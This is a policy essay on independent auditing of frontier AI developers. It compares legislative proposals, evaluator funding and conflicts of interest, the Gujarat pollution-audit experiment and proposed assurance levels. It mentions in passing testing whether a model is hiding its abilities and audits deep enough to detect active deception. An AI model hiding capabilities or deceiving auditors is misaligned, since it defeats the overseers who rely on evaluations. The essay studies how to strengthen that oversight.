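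Checking companies only against their own promises also rewards vague promises. Under the text passed by the Illinois Senate, a developer could be fined for not complying with its own framework. A company that promises outside evaluators 20 business days could then be fined for giving them 15, while a competitor that promises "appropriate" testing could give them five and argue that it had complied. Illinois partly guards against this by requiring frameworks to cover certain subjects, including how the developer sets its danger thresholds and uses outside assessors, but the developer still decides what to say about them. Minimum standards set by the state, as California's experts propose, would remove much of the advantage of being vague.

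### Whether to make outside testing compulsory

One argument for requiring outside testing by law is that companies can otherwise stop cooperating whenever testing becomes inconvenient. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the UK's AI Security Institute, and Z.ai commissioned no outside tests. Rif Saurous of METR told California senators that auditors are "under soft pressure" to keep good relations with the companies so that they will be invited back. A legal duty would not end that pressure if companies still chose their auditors, but it would at least prevent them from going without outside testing.

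Competition strengthens the argument for a legal minimum. A developer that gives evaluators a month may lose customers to one that gives them a weekend. If every developer must allow the same minimum time, a careful company loses much less by waiting. This may be one reason OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, although large companies can also afford to comply with rules that would burden a smaller rival.

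The cost of an audit is a weak objection for companies of this size. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the lightest kind of audit would cost at most 0.12% of revenue for the smallest company that Illinois law covers. Deeper audits would cost more, and delaying a release could easily cost more than the audit itself. The delay is a serious burden if the test finds nothing, but it also gives the tester time to find problems.

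A stronger objection is that there are too few evaluators. Suppose nine developers each release four models a year, and testing one model for one type of risk takes six people 20 working days. That comes to 4,320 person-days a year, or about 20 people working full time. Covering the code's four main types of risk would take about 80 people. The industry can afford to hire that many, but few people have the skills, and a new requirement could move some of them from looking for unknown dangers to filling in compliance reports.

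Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill, thought small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. His view is more convincing for a check of internal procedures than for a test of whether a model is hiding its abilities. Firms have time to hire and train people before the 2028 start date, and a guaranteed market is an incentive to do so.

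TechNet, an industry group, objected that Illinois would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The objection is fair, since two auditors could disagree about whether a company has "substantially complied" with a loosely worded framework. Judging whether a model is safe enough would be even more subjective. But the objection supports writing better standards at least as much as it supports having no audits, and auditors' disagreements would help standards writers find unclear requirements.

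The most serious danger is a superficial audit, which can be worse than none. If a company writes an easy policy and hires an undemanding firm to confirm compliance, customers and officials may worry less than they should. Competition between verifiers, which Fathom favours, could produce better methods, but developers might prefer whichever verifier asks for least. The power to revoke a verifier's licence helps only once someone notices its bad work. Having the state assign auditors would address the problem of lenient verifiers more directly, provided the state knows enough to choose well.

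Legislators could reduce box-ticking by specifying the conditions for a serious test and leaving the methods open. Nobody yet knows how to certify a frontier model as safe, and a detailed procedure written in 2026 could be obsolete by the time Illinois's first audits begin. But a law could already guarantee evaluators 20 business days with the version the company intends to release, let them publish their conclusions, and require the company to answer each recommendation in writing. Evaluators would still have to decide what to test, and officials would need some power to act on a bad result.

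## Does independence change what testers report?

Illinois will let a developer choose and pay its own auditor, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The Indian state of Gujarat ran its pollution audits in a similar way, and an experiment there gives unusually good evidence of how this affects what auditors report.

### Auditing factories in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to hire an audit firm every year. The auditors visit in three seasons, measure the pollution, and report to the factory and the state regulator. On paper, a firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke a dishonest firm's certificate.

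Factories could shop around for a favourable report, which auditors and factories both said could cost as little as $200 to $300. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the estimated cost of doing one properly. Some auditors probably reported readings they had not taken.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 factories under the old rules and made four changes for the other 233, which they picked at random:

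- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' earned more than the others.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported that a factory met the pollution standard 29% of the time, often with a figure just below the limit. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the difference remained when the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems. The new system therefore seems to have changed how firms behaved, not just attracted more honest ones.

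Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's, a modest difference compared with the usual variation between factories. The dirtiest factories cut their pollution most. They also had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for the worst offenders.

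The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every treatment factory got all of them. Testing every combination would have meant splitting the factories into 16 groups of about 30, and groups that small would probably not have given clear answers. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence, outside the randomised comparison, that the accuracy bonus helped on its own.

They also argue that the changes reinforced each other. Without spot checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. And an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements has a reason to skip them, whoever assigned the job. The Gujarat results therefore don't show that changing who pays is enough.

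### Accountants and credit raters

The evidence from finance is more mixed. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from consulting for Enron and overlooked signs of fraud. The case shows that money can corrupt an audit, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

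*Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) tested whether consulting fees generally make auditors lenient. Auditors are supposed to issue a "going concern" opinion when they doubt that a company will survive the next year, and few managers want to receive one. If fees had this effect, audit firms that earned more from consulting for a struggling client should have issued fewer of these warnings. The study found no significant link. One explanation is that an auditor can lose more from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than it can gain by pleasing one client. But clients chose and paid all of these auditors, so the study provides little evidence about what would happen if someone else did.

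Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of credit rating agencies that found more cause for concern. Griffin and Tang studied an agency that rated complex bundles of debt and found that the team monitoring the ratings judged them more accurately than the team closer to the business. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that the same companies received from an agency they paid and from one paid by investors. The gap between the ratings was larger when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

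These results are consistent if payment distorts reports mainly when the auditor risks little by filing a false one. Gujarat's auditors faced little oversight, while a large accounting firm can lose a lawsuit over a false report. AI evaluators fall in between, because they depend heavily on their reputations but no regulator yet inspects their work.

### What carries over to AI

Some claims about AI can be rechecked, much as an engineer can return to a factory and measure the same chimney. A second team can rerun a test on the same version of a model, or read the logs to see whether a safeguard was switched on. Even occasional checks would be a strong deterrent. If an evaluator misreported ten results and each had an independent 20% chance of being rechecked, the chance of at least one recheck would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

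METR agreed with Anthropic's "very low" risk rating for Claude Opus 4.6 while rejecting much of the reasoning behind it, but had no measurement to check the rating against. A bonus for accuracy wouldn't work for judgements like this, because nobody can score them. Paying evaluators for agreeing with each other would be worse, because it would penalise an evaluator who noticed something the others had missed.

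Bias would also look different in AI. No evidence has emerged that evaluators such as METR or Apollo invent results. Pressure is more likely to affect which questions they ask and how strongly they word their findings. The people who investigated the Hugging Face incident took no payment from OpenAI, but they disclosed that concern about discouraging future invitations had influenced some of what they wrote.

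Random assignment would be difficult too. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms took the same readings in the same way, so one could easily replace another. But SecureBio and Apollo test for such different dangers that neither could do the other's job at short notice.

The fall in pollution may be the finding that applies least well to AI. Gujarat's factories faced a regulator that could punish them, whereas an AI developer can often receive an accurate and damaging report and carry on. More honest testing would still inform the public, but it might not change the developer's behaviour much unless someone could act on the results.

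This question is easier to study in AI in one respect, because a model can be copied exactly. A developer could give the same checkpoint to several teams, some chosen by the developer and others drawn by lottery from a qualified list, and then compare their reports. The experiment would be small because there are so few evaluators, but it would directly test whether those chosen by the developer reach milder conclusions.

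### Who pays the evaluators

METR gets its funding from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes nothing from AI companies except free use of their models, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers.

AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, sets a different limit on industry ties. Its co-founder Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, used to work at OpenAI. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that its donors include several current and former employees of frontier companies, but no current executives. No donor provides most of its money. AVERI sees itself mainly as a think tank, so these ties matter less than they would for a regular evaluator, but it has also piloted a way to give auditors non-public information, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

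SecureBio asks some companies to cover the costs of an assessment and takes no payment from others. Each public report discloses which arrangement applied, and payment never depends on the result. SecureBio also keeps some of its test questions private. If a model does much better on the questions SecureBio shares with others than on the private ones, the shared questions may have been in its training data.

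Under SecureBio's rules, developers may not redact its results to hide unfavourable findings. This is hard to reconcile with its current review for Anthropic, because Anthropic can decide what SecureBio publishes. SecureBio may not be breaking its rules, since they cover assessments of models and it is reviewing a chapter in a company's report. Readers would still expect the same protection in both cases.

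Other evaluators, such as Accenture, are businesses. Vals AI, which builds tests of how models perform industry-specific tasks, announced $40 million in new investment in August and grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026, according to CNBC (2026).

Good tests can be very expensive, so evaluators that charge are not necessarily greedy. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes a request to the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder hacking test that would require models to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive said that to build it responsibly, the company would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

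### AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard is meant to set minimum conditions for all of these organisations, however they are funded. According to SecureBio, it has five parts: enough access and resources, few conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods and results, and protection of sensitive information. Evaluators that adopt it answer questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest.

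SecureBio asks for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, to see what the model could do if someone got around its safeguards. It reports which versions it tested and for how long. If it redacts anything, it says whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. It also says when its access was too limited for an adequate assessment.

Thanks to these disclosures, the public knows that SecureBio had only four working days with OpenAI's Astra model, but AEF-1 could not get SecureBio more time. Brundage, whose colleagues helped write AEF-1, calls it an early "bronze standard". He wants a more detailed "gold standard" that would specify, for example, when a company should give auditors information about training.

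Evaluators could strengthen even the bronze standard by refusing work that falls far short of it. An evaluator that refuses alone may lose its place to a less demanding one, but if most members of the forum refused the same terms, a developer that wanted a credible test would have to offer better ones.

### Dependence without payment

Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He attributes short testing periods, limited access and expensive tests to this. Testers often share a single connection to the model with other outsiders and soon reach its usage limit, so they may not be able to use all the days they are given.

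METR could now afford to pay for some of the computing it gets for free. It used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing in the Hugging Face investigation, which is less than 0.6% of the $71 million in commitments it raised in the six months to August 2026. It would still need developers' permission to test unreleased models, and to get that permission for gpt-oss it had to accept a nondisclosure agreement.

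Testers' careers create a subtler conflict of interest. Koivula and Tlaie note that evaluators often recruit from AI companies, and that former employees may still own shares they are not yet allowed to sell. A tester who hopes to work for a developer later also has a reason to soften criticism of it. No fund can remove these incentives, but waiting periods and rules on shareholdings can reduce them.

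Donors can have interests of their own. In September 2026, a widely read post alleged that money from Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, reaches METR through foundations. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the allegation without checking it. Moskovitz has said that his foundation holds all the shares and that they bring him no personal benefit. Two months after the post, METR published a report contradicting Anthropic's account of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, which is some evidence against bias. Still, a ban on money from developers and their employees doesn't cover people who own shares in them. METR's website names many of its donors but not how much each gave, and publishing the larger amounts would let readers judge for themselves.

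### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie want leading developers to pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. They estimated in 2025 that a leading developer would pay about $10 million to $50 million if each company contributed 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set minimum qualifications for assessors and rotate them between companies. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference.

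This resembles the first two changes in Gujarat, where a neutral party chose the auditor and a central fund paid the fee. Who chooses the auditor probably matters more than who pays. Before these changes, Gujarat already made factories change auditors every few years, but each factory picked the next one and false reports remained common. Rotating testers will do little for AI if the developer picks the replacements.

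The proposal lacks Gujarat's spot checks, but the fund could easily add them by paying a second team to repeat a random share of each assessor's tests. This would cost more than a single assessment but much less than duplicating every assessment.

Another important difference is that in Gujarat the researchers raised the money and the factories paid nothing. Developers that contribute voluntarily could threaten to stop contributing after a harsh report. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the developers' own Frontier Model Forum should start the fund. That would be quick, because the Forum already has a smaller fund for AI safety research, but a compulsory levy would protect assessors better. Developers would also have to give the chosen assessors access, or the fund could pay for an assessment that never took place.

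### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues call their four grades of audit AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can see | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, including the model's reasoning, and some internal information | Possible, with early pilots complete |
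| AAL-2: moderate | At least several months | Also grey-box access, internal safety documents, past incidents and staff from across the company | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3: high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and any area of concern | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | Enough about systems, hardware and decisions to detect active deception | Not yet feasible |

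They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The two lower levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the developer's own tests, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements.

The higher levels also guard against conclusions that are true but misleading. An auditor might correctly find that a developer's main product is well protected, even though a version for one customer or a tool that only staff use has weaker safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to look at the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

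A high level doesn't make an auditor independent. A firm that earned most of its income from one developer could spend years inside that company, see everything and still understate the risks. Brundage and colleagues propose separate protections, including standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that the United States created after Enron to oversee financial auditors. It could withdraw an AI auditor's accreditation for poor work, a penalty that auditors who filed false reports in Gujarat rarely faced in practice.

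Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce helped write the paper, and all three organizations could gain work or influence if audits became standard. This is a good reason for people outside the field to help set the final rules. The proposal still deserves consideration, because few other people know enough to write one.

### When distance costs knowledge

Evaluators of frontier AI often need time inside a company to learn what to ask for, as the Hugging Face investigators did. By contrast, someone new to a factory can measure its wastewater about as well as an auditor who has visited for years.

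Much of the best knowledge also comes from people with past ties to developers. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can evaluate models too. These groups could be more independent of developers, but they would need better access than ordinary users have to learn as much as specialist evaluators can.

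Evaluators can get some of the benefits of both closeness to the developer and independence by dividing the work. Griffin and Tang's study of a rating agency suggests that people further from the client may judge better, even within the same organisation. One team could negotiate access and work alongside the developer's staff, while colleagues outside that relationship decide how strongly to word the conclusions. Those colleagues would need to see the original evidence rather than a summary, which could reflect the first team's sympathies.

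Small evaluators must also protect the secrets they receive. METR's *Updates* reports two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but developers can reasonably ask for strong security before sharing more with evaluators.

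Money is becoming less of an obstacle, at least for METR. In 2024, a philanthropic initiative provided about $17 million for its work, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). CNBC puts METR's total contributions that year at $13.6 million, presumably because not all of the grant arrived at once. The $71 million from 2026 is a very large sum for an organisation with fewer than 50 full-time staff, but it too consists of commitments, so it doesn't mean METR's yearly income has grown fivefold.

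METR has found it harder to hire than to raise money, and Barnes has said that the number of people able to evaluate AI systems independently isn't growing fast enough. A ban on hiring anyone who has worked for a developer would make the shortage much worse. Barring new recruits from testing their former employer's models for a year or two would do far less harm, because they could test another company's models in the meantime.
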